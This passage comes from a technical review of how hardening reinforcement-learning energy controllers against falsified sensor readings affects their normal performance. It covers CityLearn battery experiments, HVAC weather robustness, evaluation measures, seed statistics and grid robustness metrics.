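| CityLearn | Districts of buildings with batteries, heat pumps, hot-water tanks, electric cars and solar panels | The electrical network, separate rooms and indoor humidity |
| Sinergym | Heating and cooling in a building, using the detailed EnergyPlus model | The electrical network and coordination between buildings |
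| BOPTEST | A set of detailed building models with their heating and cooling equipment | Electric cars, occupants' reactions and whole districts |
| PowerGym | Voltage on local power lines with capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries | Indoor temperatures, occupants and very fast electrical changes |
| Grid2Op | High-voltage grids with substations, line limits and outages | Buildings, local lines and very fast swings in voltage and frequency |

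CityLearn models a heat pump as an ideal refrigeration cycle whose efficiency depends only on temperature, and Nweye and colleagues say the simulator still needs validation in real districts. They recommend it for quick comparisons between controllers, and more detailed models for absolute figures on energy and cost. A clean cost measured in CityLearn is therefore better evidence of which controller is cheaper than of the actual energy bill.

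A simulator's design can also rule out a kind of harm. In CityLearn, a backup controller prevents attacks on a battery controller from leaving occupants cold. Comfort can suffer only when the learned controller runs the heat pump itself.

*GridLearn* (2021) added a model of power flows to CityLearn to study how buildings affect voltage on a network of 33 connection points. *RL2Grid* (2025) defines common tasks, rewards and safety constraints for grid operation, so that different groups can compare results. In most of these tools, experimenters have to insert the false readings themselves between the simulator and the policy. The results show how much damage an attacker with access could do, but not how hard it is to get access.

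### Measures of a whole run

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Add up the rewards over the run | Which part of the reward changed |
| Energy use | Add up the electricity bought from the grid | Whether the purchases came at a bad time |
| Cost | Multiply each hour's purchases by the price | Discomfort and wear on equipment |
| Peak demand | Take the highest consumption of each day or of the whole run | Everything outside the peak hour |
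| Ramping | Add up the changes in consumption from hour to hour | Whether the swings came when the grid was under strain |
| Comfort violations | Multiply the degrees outside the comfort band by the hours they last | One very hot room, if averaged with many good ones |
| Voltage violations | Count the places and hours outside the permitted band, and record how far outside | A plain count treats a tiny deviation like a large one |
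| Time to blackout | Count the steps until the grid fails | The cost of the actions that kept it running |

Broda-Milian and colleagues rank electricity consumption as most important for grid stability, followed by daily peaks and then ramping. Rapid swings are unlikely to destabilise a grid if consumption and peaks stay low.

The return is a poor guide to safety because savings can offset violations. Suppose one controller spends €100 and leaves rooms outside their comfort band by 2 degree-hours, while another spends €94 and leaves them outside by 8. If the reward deducts spending plus €1 per degree-hour, both score −102. The hardened controller's test score should also exclude its training penalty, since the building's owner does not pay it.

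Averages can also hide discomfort. In a CityLearn test, Nweye and colleagues increased the reward's penalty for overcooling a home. At the highest penalty, electricity use fell by 12%, from 385 to 338 kWh, but discomfort almost doubled, from 202 to 400 degree-hours. The average gap between the indoor temperature and its target stayed below 1.5 °C at every setting, so a table with only energy use and the average gap would have made the change look harmless.

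Measures of individual decisions can also mislead. In the battery experiments, ordinary gradient attacks changed about 99% of the controller's actions but barely raised the building's consumption, because most of the new actions were close to the old ones.

### Lessons from robots

Small errors can also add up, making a controller's overall performance worse than any single decision suggests. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) give an example from driving in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, which evaluates 456 neural networks on three robot tasks. They trained the driving networks to copy a human driver's steering from camera images, using a range of attack budgets, and then let them drive in a simulator. They ran each combination of network type and budget 400 times, half in summer and winter conditions like those in training, and half in autumn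 or at night.

Most of the unhardened networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of the hardened networks trained with the largest budgets could drive safely, and hardening was especially harmful in autumn. A designer who looked only at errors on single images might have missed how many cars would crash.

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of normal performance outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Their driving tests showed a large loss but included no attacker, so they do not measure the gain. In the second task, where a network recognises hand signals that control a robot, the gain was often larger than the loss.

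| Network for hand signals | Hardening | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million parameters) | None | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | Medium budget | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Large (304 million parameters) | None | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Largest budget, improved method | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The two accuracy columns come from different sets of images, so only comparisons within a column are reliable. Hardening lowered ResNet50's clean accuracy by 25 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 75 points. The largest network's clean accuracy rose by 3 points, which is within the normal variation between training runs. However, the hardened version scored about 5 points lower on clean images than the best unhardened network, a smaller one that scored 94.1%. Whether hardening appears to reduce clean accuracy therefore depends on which unhardened model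 it is compared with.

The order-of-magnitude claim holds better for the third task, navigation by laser scanner, where newer techniques improved accuracy by a few points and training with a formal safety guarantee reduced it by around 10. All three tasks used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples instead of rewards. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much robust training would reduce the performance of a reinforcement learning battery controller when it is not under attack. The driving test is still a good model for energy experiments because it counts failures over a complete run.

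### Reading a ratio

Researchers often divide a measure by its value for the same building without a learned controller. This lets them compare large and small buildings, or mild and severe winters. In CityLearn, an electricity score of 0.88 means the house buys 12% less electricity than it would without battery control. A score of 1 means no benefit, and a score above 1 means the controller makes the house buy more.

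If hardening raises the clean score from 0.88 to 0.93, the clean score is 5 points worse, the house buys almost 6% more electricity than with the standard controller, and it loses 42% of its savings. All three figures describe the same result, so a report should include the two scores as well as the percentage.

The ratio of a controller's bill to the baseline bill can be unstable when the baseline is small. Suppose a controller saves two houses €8 a month each. If their baseline bills were €100 and €10, the ratios are 0.92 and 0.20. The controller is no better in the second house, which probably has large solar panels.

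A baseline with no control is also easy to beat. Comparing against it shows whether a controller does anything useful, but an operator needs to know whether the controller does better than the fallback controller. In one CityLearn test by Nweye and colleagues, a rule tuned to discharge batteries at peak times cut the average daily peak by 2.6% more than a learned controller did. The learned controller's reward was based on electricity consumption, so it was not trained to reduce that peak.

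According to Nweye and colleagues, measures that need a baseline are less suitable for real buildings, because nobody can run the same week twice in the same building.

### Equal training for both controllers

If the standard controller is undertrained, hardening seems to reduce performance only slightly, or even to improve it. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows that a single setting can change which method scores higher. On one task, lowering the limit on how far PPO may change its policy in each update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The three methods then overtook a rival method.

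A fair comparison gives the standard and robust controllers at least the same amount of training data. If a designer trains a standard controller for another million steps with attacks, the standard controller it is compared with also needs another million steps, without attacks. Equal data may still not be enough, because one controller may need more training than the other. Broda-Milian and colleagues had to train a PPO controller with continuous actions for 80 times as many episodes, and change its reward, before it matched the electricity use of the version with discrete actions. Both controllers should therefore train until their scores stop improving, with a similar search for good settings.

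A software error can affect the results of several methods. Andam and colleagues found that an incorrect routine in the original code for the SA penalty had carried over into later methods built on it. They rewrote the main methods separately, trained each for the same number of steps and searched for good settings for each.

The selection process slightly favours hardened controllers because the reported scores come from the controller that did best under attack, after those with poor clean performance were discarded. A designer who trains only once should expect worse results.

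### Attacks that adapt to each controller

An attack that worked on the standard controller may fail on the hardened one merely because its weaknesses are different. Andam and colleagues trained six hardened controllers and attacked each with the same 432 versions of a learned attacker, which differed only in their settings. The strongest 5% of versions against one controller overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another.

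They also used three types of attacker. The first chooses harmful readings using estimates of the return from each action. The second learns the false readings directly, as in ATLA, and the third learns which bad action to cause, as in PA-ATLA. None was always the strongest.

| Hardened controller | Clean return | Attacker that estimates returns | Attacker that learns readings | Attacker that learns bad actions |
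|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA, Walker2d | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| ATLA, HalfCheetah | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| RaC-Radial, HalfCheetah | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |

If tested against only the attacker that learns readings, the PA-ATLA controller would seem to keep 81% of its clean return, but it keeps only 28% against the attacker that estimates returns.

Thorough testing takes a lot of computing time. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers for each controller, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier work. They put the computing time at about 1,382 processor-hours for one method on one robot, or 58 days on a single processor core. Trying fewer settings at random saved time, but none of four such searches, which tried 7 to 56 settings, found an attack as strong as the full search did.

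Two simple checks catch many weak tests. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* repeats its gradient attack from five random starting points and keeps the worst result, because a single start can underestimate the damage. An experimenter can also raise the attack budget step by step. A larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does, so if the worst-case score improves as the budget grows, the search has failed to find the worst attack.

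### Measuring robustness and recovery on a power grid

The EU's AI Act requires robustness from AI systems in high-risk sectors but does not specify how to measure it. For power grids, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose comparing the same run with and without false readings. Their robustness measures include the lost reward, the number of steps before the grid fails, how many actions change and how different the new actions are. They also divide the reward by the number of actions, which exposes unnecessary switching.

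Resilience is the ability to recover. It can be measured by how long performance keeps falling, how far it falls and how long it takes to return. In one example, the reward fell for about 190 five-minute steps (16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (9 hours).

One study tested an existing learned controller on a small 14-point grid in Grid2Op, averaging results over 35 runs of up to 28 simulated days. With random errors that imitated faulty measurements, and a 20% chance of a new error at each step, the grid survived about 95% as long as it did without errors. A gradient attacker that could change each reading by up to 10% also left total reward and survival time above 90% of normal. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning pushed both below 30%. Testing with only random errors and gradient attacks would have made the controller look robust.

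The learned attacker could also replace some readings with zero or a very large number, while the gradient attacker had to stay within 10%. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the extra damage came from learning when and where to attack.

The learned attacker appeared milder than the gradient attacker on some recovery measures. It caused 0.38 drops in reward per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.62, and its deepest drop was smaller, probably because many runs ended in a blackout before more drops could happen. Recovery figures are therefore meaningful only alongside survival time. Tjhay and colleagues do not yet set pass marks for any of the measures, and they tested no hardened version of the controller, so their results do not show how much performance hardening would sacrifice when there is no attack.

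### How many repeats are enough?

Training a neural network involves many random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them. Two controllers that differ only in their seeds can perform very differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore treats a result from one seed as an anecdote. For $n$ seeds with average score $\bar X$ and standard deviation $s$, it gives the 95% confidence interval

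$$\bar X \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ is a factor that shrinks as the number of seeds grows. Suppose a battery controller's savings vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The margin of error is about 5 points with three seeds, 2.5 with five and 0.9 with twenty. Three seeds could not reliably detect a clean cost of 4 points.

Average scores from only a few seeds can be unreliable. In CRAX, the margin of error was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first few runs happened to agree.

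Many papers calculate the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing samples from the observed scores and recording how much their average varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends a form of this for studies with a few runs on each of several tasks. *Position* (2024) warns that such intervals often fail with few seeds, and estimates that reliable comparisons could need hundreds or thousands of seeds.

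For a single task run with only a few seeds, a bootstrapped confidence interval can miss the true average more often than its stated level implies. This happens because a bootstrapped average can never fall outside the range of the observed scores. If scores are equally likely to land above or below the true average, the scores from three seeds all land on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so a "95%" interval contains it at most 75% of the time. With five seeds the limit is about 94%.

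Worst-case scores vary more between training seeds than averages do. In the path-finding study, three seeds had average success rates under attack of 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but their rates under the most damaging setting were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. Nakanishi and colleagues trained eight seeds but tested only the median one to save computing time, so their results describe a typical controller but not how badly an unlucky one would perform.

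The choice of average also matters. The interquartile mean discards the best and worst quarters of the results, which stops a few extreme scores from distorting the average, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains. In a safety test, though, the worst quarter may matter most. Andam and colleagues compared five controllers under 432 attacks and found that one that sometimes failed catastrophically ranked higher on both the mean and the median than one that never did.

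They recommend reporting the lowest score together with the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average score over the worst attacks, up to a chosen share of the total. With 2,328 attackers, a 1% CVaR averages the scores under the 23 most damaging. The chosen share can change which method scores higher. On Walker2d, Advis beat the SA penalty over the worst 2% of attacks or fewer, but lost to it over larger shares.

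Repeating the same test year adds little information. CityLearn replays recorded weather and prices, and Broda-Milian and colleagues found no significant variation between episodes with a fixed policy. New evidence has to come from other years, buildings or climates, which can change the result. In the simulated neighbourhoods of Nweye and colleagues, learned battery control cut average daily peaks by 8% in California and 42% in Texas, but made little difference in Vermont. The cost of hardening may be just as uneven, since the office that starts cooling 2 °C early spends more on energy in July but hardly any more in January.

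### The problem with comparing regret alone

Suppose a test gives these electricity scores, where lower is better:

| Controller | No attack | Worst attack | Adversarial regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Hardened | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Timer that charges at night | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Idle battery | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The hardened controller has a third of the standard one's regret, yet it uses more electricity both with and without an attack, so it would be the worse choice even under constant attack. If regret were the only measure, the idle battery would tie for the best score. In CityLearn, Broda-Milian and colleagues also found that their hardened controller had the smaller regret under every attack but used more electricity than the standard one under ordinary gradient attacks.

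Plotting each controller's clean performance against its worst-case performance avoids this mistake. A controller can be ruled out if another does better on both. Here the timer does better on both than the hardened controller and the idle battery, which leaves a choice between the timer and the standard controller.

One hardened controller is only one point on its method's trade-off curve. Drawing the curve requires training controllers at several hardening strengths, with several random seeds for each, and plotting the results with margins of error. Two methods may look different only because one was hardened more strongly. Comparing their curves shows whether one method performs better under attack when both perform equally well without attacks.

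The fallback controller needs to be tested under the same attacks. The timer reads only a clock, so false prices and temperatures cannot affect it. A rule that turns on the cooling when a thermometer passes 25 °C can do so too early or too late if an attacker shifts the reading, and its position on the plot has to reflect the resulting loss of performance.

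## What has been measured in building energy control?

The most complete measurements come from a simulation of one house with one battery. Adversarial training made the battery's controller perform worse on ordinary days, and the adversarially trained controller still bought more electricity than one without that training when both faced ordinary gradient attacks. Giving the controller a fixed list of actions instead of a continuous range cut the extra electricity use under attack by about three quarters, with almost no loss of performance. Researchers have also tested controllers for groups of buildings and for heating and cooling, but those tests provide much less evidence of how much performance is lost to protection.

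### The house and its controller

Broda-Milian and colleagues used the CityLearn house with 31 readings described earlier. The house comes from a 2022 CityLearn competition and replays a year of recorded data from Californian homes with solar panels. Six readings encode the time and date, 17 cover the weather and the carbon intensity of grid electricity, and eight concern the building itself, such as its load, its battery charge and the electricity price. The master's thesis behind the paper, Broda-Milian's *The ART of CityLearn* (2024), describes the training attempts in more detail, including the failures.

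A PPO controller chose one of 20 actions each hour, from discharging the whole battery to charging it fully. Broda-Milian found that performance fell sharply with fewer than ten actions and that 24 actions worked about as well as 20.

The reward was the negative of the electricity the house bought. Of the five rewards Broda-Milian compared, this one gave the lowest consumption and daily peaks but slightly the worst ramping, which is the change in demand from hour to hour. After 500 training episodes of one simulated year each, the controller scored 0.88 on electricity use, 0.89 on daily peaks and 1.09 on ramping, where 1 is the score of the same house without a battery, so ramping was worse than with no battery.

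### Attacks that changed every action and barely moved the bill

| Condition | Electricity use | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Gradient attack with a limit on each change | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Gradient attack seeking the smallest change | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Attack aiming for the worst action each hour | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The two milder attacks changed about 99% of the controller's actions, yet the house still bought less electricity than it would have without a battery. The limited gradient attack typically moved the action by two or three places in the list of 20 actions, where each place is about a tenth of the battery's capacity. It switched charging to discharging, or the reverse, in only about 6% of hours.

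For the most damaging attack, Broda-Milian trained a second network on the controller's reward with the sign reversed, so that it learned the worst action for each hour. False readings then pushed the controller towards that action, and the battery switched between charging and discharging nearly every hour. The electricity score counts what the house buys but gives no credit for what it sends back to the grid, which helps explain how a single battery could more than triple the score.

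The errors in this attack were about ten times larger than in the milder ones and shifted the temperature readings by several degrees every hour, which anyone who plotted them would notice. The score of 3.27 is therefore a poor estimate of what a careful attacker would achieve, though it shows how badly the battery could behave under someone else's control.

### The controller that stopped using its battery

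Broda-Milian hardened the controller with ATLA, which alternates between training the controller and training a learned attacker. The attacker could alter every reading except the time and date. Training failed with the first set of limits, so Broda-Milian had to reduce them.

| Reading | First limit, share of the reading's range | Reduced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | 90% | 52% |
| Direct sunlight | 75% | 45% |
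| Humidity | 62% | 36% |
| Household load | 61% | 37% |
| Battery charge | 47% | 32% |
| Outdoor temperature | 26% | 16% |

Under the first limits, the controller ended up never charging or discharging the battery. False readings cannot make such a controller perform worse, but the battery also provides no benefit.

Unlike in the two-price example, leaving the battery idle was almost certainly not the best possible protection in this house, because the attacker could not alter the clock. A controller that followed only the clock, charging at midday when the panels produce most and discharging in the evening, would have been just as immune and would probably have saved something. The idle policy therefore looks like the kind of training trap described earlier, and Broda-Milian also describes it as a local optimum. A PPO controller with continuous actions tended to get stuck in much the same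 way without an attacker, so controllers seem to fall into idleness easily in this simulator.

The reduced limits let the controller learn a useful policy, but halving them again made the attacker too weak to lower the controller's reward. The usable range was therefore narrow, because the limits that kept the controller from learning a useful policy were at most about three times those that made the attacker too weak.

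Lengthening each turn from 20 to 100 episodes also helped, because it gave the controller time to adapt before the attacker changed again. Training the controller first, against an attacker that still made random changes, produced the best result. Broda-Milian suggests that random noise may improve training in CityLearn generally.

ATLA failed with a SAC controller because training collapsed under the reduced limits. With limits half that size, the controller adapted once, then collapsed on the attacker's next turn. Broda-Milian abandoned this combination, so the results below apply only to the PPO controller with 20 actions.

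### What the hardened controller gained and lost

The hardened controller relied less on the battery's charge and the household's load, and more on the time and date, because its training opponent could falsify the charge and load readings by a third of their range. Those two had been among the three most important readings for the unhardened controller. The charge reading matters because it is hard to decide whether to charge a battery without knowing how full it is. The time is a rough substitute for the lost information because household demand follows a daily pattern.

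Training against a learned attacker protected the controller well against attackers of that kind, and a newly trained one had almost no effect. The controller also lost less performance than the unhardened one under every other attack. Gradient attacks still changed its actions about as often as the unhardened controller's (99.0% against 99.1% of the time for one attack, and 44.7% against 39.0% for another), but the wrong actions did less harm.

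On ordinary days, the hardened controller did worse than the unhardened one on electricity use, cost, daily peaks and ramping. The thesis shows the size of these losses only in charts. For electricity use, the loss was larger than the benefit of hardening under ordinary gradient attacks, which had raised the unhardened controller's score by only 0.03 to 0.05. During attacks, the hardened controller did better on cost, peaks and ramping.

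Hardening looked more worthwhile against black-box attacks. Under the strongest one, electricity use rose less than half as much with the hardened controller as with the unhardened one. Broda-Milian and colleagues expect black-box attacks to be more common in practice because these attacks require less access. They also need larger errors, which are easier to spot.

They do not recommend ATLA for this task in general. They think it could make sense for a hydroelectric plant or a very large battery, whose consumption could affect the whole grid, but not for a home. The results support the advice about homes better than the advice about large plants, because they rank total consumption as the most important measure for grid stability, and hardening often brought no net benefit on that measure. The case for hardening would be stronger for an operator who cares most about peaks.

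The assessment of ATLA also depends on the choice of controller. Small false readings barely raised the electricity use of the PPO controller with 20 actions, so it had little to gain from protection. A SAC controller had far more to gain, but ATLA could not train it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adversarial training is worthwhile for a fragile battery controller.

### A list of actions instead of a continuous range

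The form of the controller's output gave protection with a smaller loss of performance. Broda-Milian and colleagues attacked three unhardened controllers with false readings small enough to pass their statistical checks for tampering. The table gives the adversarial regret on each score.

| Controller | Electricity use | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 actions | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
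| PPO, continuous actions | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC, continuous actions | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

The three controllers used similar amounts of electricity without an attack. If each started from 0.88, the attack eliminated about a fifth of the savings of the controller with 20 actions, 71% of SAC's and 87% of the continuous PPO controller's. The exception was ramping, which rose least for SAC.

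A stronger attack, which could change every reading by up to 0.05 and aimed to reverse the battery, widened the gap. It reversed SAC's choice between charging and discharging in 96% of hours and raised its electricity score to 1.24, worse than having no battery. It reversed the choice of the controller with 20 actions in 26% of hours, and that controller scored 0.96. A black-box attacker needed a limit of about 0.13 to cancel the 20-action controller's savings, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the two continuous controllers.

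Under the same direct attack, the SAC controller's action moved by an average of 0.58 on a scale from −1 (full discharge) to 1 (full charge), while the PPO controller's moved by 0.13. A plausible reason is that SAC outputs a single number, which an attack can push steadily in one direction, while PPO chooses from a list of actions. To change PPO's choice, the attack has to raise another action's score above the current choice's, and the runner-up is usually a neighbouring action that is nearly as good.

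With the same training time, the protected controller, which had 20 actions, performed nearly as well as SAC on ordinary days. Controllers with fewer than ten actions performed poorly, so using too short a list of actions would reduce performance more.

However, neither comparison isolates the effect of the list. SAC and PPO are different training algorithms. The continuous PPO controller also needed a different reward and much longer training, either of which could have made it more fragile. Both comparisons found an effect in the same direction, so the list is still the most likely explanation.

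The attacks may also have been poorly suited to a controller that picks from a list of actions. A simple gradient attack did more damage than a more sophisticated one with ten times as many search steps, so Broda-Milian suspected that the quantity both attacks maximised was not the best measure of harm. A better attack could narrow the gap. The controller that scored 3.27 under large errors chose from 20 actions, so using a list does not protect against an attacker who can change the readings a lot.

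### How far do the battery results carry?

The benefit of choosing from a list of actions probably depends on the equipment. A battery with 20 settings has a nearly equivalent action on either side of most choices. An air conditioner or water heater that can only be on or off has no such neighboring actions, so any changed action is a complete reversal. Broda-Milian expects attacks on such equipment to raise consumption in direct proportion to the number of actions they change. The 99% success rate that did little harm to the battery could then raise consumption greatly.

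Another limit is that training and testing used the same recorded year. The hardened controller learned to rely on the date and time, and it had hundreds of passes through that year to learn when demand was high. In a new year, or after the household bought an electric car, this reliance might hurt performance more than it did in the test. The published scores also don't include the spread across training runs, so it is unclear how much they would change with another random seed.

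Broda-Milian suggests making discrete actions the default for learned controllers of physical equipment, but asks for repeat tests in various other environments. For now, the evidence justifies those tests more than it justifies the default. A designer with a simulator can easily run such a test by training the same controller twice, once with a list of actions and once with a continuous range, and attacking both versions.

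### Groups of buildings

Many houses that share the same controller might together disturb a power grid, though a single house cannot. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite simulations of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of the total load could set off cascading failures by timing the attack well. Robustness is therefore more valuable in a district than in a single home, even if it reduces each household's controller performance by the same few per cent on ordinary days.

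Zeng, Qiu and Sun used ATLA in 2022 to defend a CityLearn district of several buildings against a learned attacker, according to Broda-Milian. Each building had its own learned controller, and the controllers shared estimates of their consumption. The researchers trained the controllers and the attacker in turns of 20 episodes, both with SAC, and found that training the controllers without an attacker first helped.

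SAC succeeded in the district but collapsed in the single house. The two experiments differed in the number of buildings and the training settings, so the contrast is weak evidence about SAC itself. It does suggest that when an ATLA run fails, poor settings may be the cause. Broda-Milian's account does not include the effect on normal operation, which an operator would need to compare the district with the single house.

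Other work on demand response, which shifts electricity use to suit the grid, has focused on the attack or on the training method. *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response* (2021) searches for damaging false inputs with particle swarm optimisation, which improves many candidate solutions in parallel. *Enhancing Cyber-Resilience in Integrated Energy System Scheduling with Demand Response* (2023) covers a larger system in which one controller schedules electricity, gas and heat together and can shift some of the demand for each. The paper trains a version of SAC with the attacker included in the decision problem and tests it in simulation.

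Using more kinds of energy could raise or lower the cost of making a controller robust to attack. A system that can switch between gas and electricity has more ways to recover from a bad decision. But an attacker has more readings to falsify, and a false gas demand reading could also disrupt the electricity schedule.

### Heating and cooling with false temperatures

Falsified temperature readings threaten heating and cooling control more directly than battery control, because a wrong heating or cooling action leaves people too hot or too cold as well as raising the bill.

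*Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems* (2023) studies a building that earns money by adjusting its heating and cooling power to follow a signal from the energy market. False sensor readings pull its consumption away from the target, so the grid gets a poorer service than it pays for. The attack accounts for the building's physics and stays within its fault-detection rules. In a detailed simulation of one building, a robust controller designed for the worst errors such an attacker could cause reduced the tracking error under attack by more than 60%.

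This controller uses a mathematical model and optimisation, without reinforcement learning, and is a possible fallback for learned controllers. If hardening improves a conventional controller's tracking of a power signal this much, a learned controller has to beat the hardened version, since a comparison with an ordinary thermostat would overstate its advantage. The 60% figure describes performance under attack, so it does not show how much accuracy the robust controller loses when the sensors have not been tampered with.

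*Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) addresses faulty sensors rather than adversarial attacks. Neural networks determine the temperature that a learned heating and cooling controller should use. The framework aims to keep rooms at the desired temperature and save energy while a sensor is faulty. Collecting enough data to train the networks could take months in a new building, so the framework also uses a simplified physical model to reduce the number of measurements needed.

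When separate networks handle bad readings before they reach the controller, the controller does not have to become cautious. If the networks recognise accurate readings and leave them alone, the building loses little performance on an ordinary day. But an attack is harder to handle than a fault, because the attacker can choose errors that the networks will accept.

### Preparing for unusual weather without neglecting normal weather

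Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of robust training that improved normal operation. In *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, they trained a PPO controller to set the heating and cooling temperatures of a 464 m² office-sized building simulated in Sinergym. The controller's readings were all accurate, so the study tests preparation for rare weather rather than resistance to an attacker.

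The reward, after multiplying out its weights, was

$$r_t = -0.00005\,P_t \;-\; 0.05\,D_t \quad \text{(second term only if the building is occupied and } D_t > 20\text{)}$$

where $P_t$ is the power draw in watts and $D_t$ is the predicted percentage of occupants who are uncomfortable. At 20% the discomfort penalty is zero. At 21% it jumps to about 1.05, as much as drawing an extra 21 kW. With a limit this sharp, a controller that has never met a heat wave can lose a lot of reward very quickly.

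The obvious remedy is to train on a wide variety of weather. Jang and colleagues described each weather pattern by five numbers, which shift the average temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunlight. One method drew these numbers at random. Another drew some at random and then replayed the patterns that the controller had found hardest to predict. Their own method, ActivePLR, also replays difficult patterns, but it creates new ones by searching for weather $\phi$ that maximises

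$$L(\phi) \;-\; \gamma\,\lVert \phi - \phi_0 \rVert$$

Here $\phi_0$ is normal weather, and $L$ measures the uncertainty in the controller's prediction of future reward. The estimate of $L$ is how much the network's outputs differ over several runs with random parts switched off. The weight $\gamma$ keeps the training weather close to normal, so the designer can use it to set how much ordinary days count.

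The researchers then tested each controller in normal Arizona weather and in five extreme patterns: a hot drought, a wet and windy storm, a humid heat wave, a cold snap and erratic weather. None of the controllers had trained on these exact patterns.

| Training | Result in normal weather | Result in extreme weather |
|---|---|---|
| Normal weather only | 8% better than either random method | Better than either random method |
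| Random weather | 9% better than fixed rules | About the same as fixed rules |
| Random weather with replay | 9% better than fixed rules | Better than fixed rules |
| ActivePLR | 9% better than training on normal weather only | Significantly better than all baselines in three of the five patterns |

Training on random weather made the controller worse on ordinary days and no better on extreme ones. Jang and colleagues suspect that much of the random weather was too unrealistic to teach the controller anything useful. An overly strong attacker in adversarial training can cause the same problem, as the idle battery shows.

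In normal weather, ActivePLR did better than plain training and 24% better than the fixed rules. This suggests that plain training had not reached the optimum. Varied weather probably helped the controller explore decisions it would not have tried in the same year of Arizona weather, repeated.

ActivePLR's gain in extreme weather was smaller than the results for individual weather patterns might suggest. It improved on plain training by 3% averaged over all six tests but by 9% in normal weather, so its overall gain across the five extremes must have been below 3%. The improvement in comfort was clearer, with ActivePLR and a close variant having 15% fewer days with comfort violations than plain training.

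Other researchers have had more success with varied weather. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) report in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* that Biemann and colleagues made controllers for a simulated data centre markedly more robust by training them with several weather models. Differences in the building, the algorithm or the weather data could explain why random weather failed for Jang and colleagues. If it failed because it was unrealistic, recorded years from several climates would be a safer source of training weather than random shifts.

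Jang and colleagues also tested the controllers in a more detailed simulation, which advanced in steps of 15 minutes instead of an hour. The reward fell by 8.5% with plain training, about 7% with the two random methods and 3.1% with ActivePLR. The researchers treat this test as a stand-in for the move to a real building, but it is a mild one because only the time step changed.

None of this shows that ActivePLR would resist false readings. A controller that has learned to respond quickly to a heat wave could even be easier to mislead with readings that falsely indicate one.

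### Newer studies and the missing evidence from real buildings

Recent studies of learned heating and cooling have given more attention to safety. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained PPO and SAC controllers for a simulated eight-zone home and added a formal safety check after training. Compared with rule-based control over a simulated year of ordinary operation, PPO cut comfort violations by 67% and SAC used 27.6% less energy. To measure any loss of performance from the safety step, one would also need each controller's results without it.

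A safety check added after training could be less demanding than adversarial training, since the controller does not have to learn to handle an attacker. But it is not a full substitute, because a check that relies on the same thermometer as the controller can approve a dangerous action if the thermometer is wrong.

The experiments with batteries, power tracking and unusual weather described here all ran in simulation. Jang and colleagues list the difficulty of getting access to real buildings as a limitation of their work and of much research on building control. Some learned controllers have run in real buildings. Mulayim and colleagues ran a month-long trial in an Indiana house, and *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites an implementation in a real building aimed at energy efficiency and indoor temperature.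 Such trials can show whether a learned controller saves energy, but isolating the performance lost to hardening requires testing a hardened controller and an unhardened one in the same building.

Hardening a controller in a real building would take far too long. Manjavacas and colleagues cite estimates that a learned controller needs 20 to 50 days of training to reach an acceptable policy. For Broda-Milian's best hardened controller, the adversarial part of training alone took seven turns of 100 simulated years each. Any field test will therefore use controllers trained in a simulator, and the measured cost will include the effects of any simulator errors.

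An operator could measure the clean cost in the field without an attack, by alternating two finished controllers week by week and comparing the bills. This would add no risk to the occupants beyond that of running a learned controller. It would take a long time, however, because the data are noisy. In the Indiana trial, a month of data left a margin of error of about 18 points either way. If the margin shrinks with the square root of the time, narrowing it to 4 points would take about twenty months for each controller. Comparing many similar homes at once would be quicker.

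## What has been measured in power grid control?

In two grid experiments, the hardened controller did better than the standard one even without an attack, by a large margin in a 2021 study of grid switching and a small one in a 2026 study of voltage control. In both studies, the standard controller still made serious mistakes on ordinary days, which left room for improvement. Another study hardened a voltage controller against forecast errors. It kept the voltage within limits but increased power losses in the lines by 4 to 12%.

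### When an attacker disconnects lines

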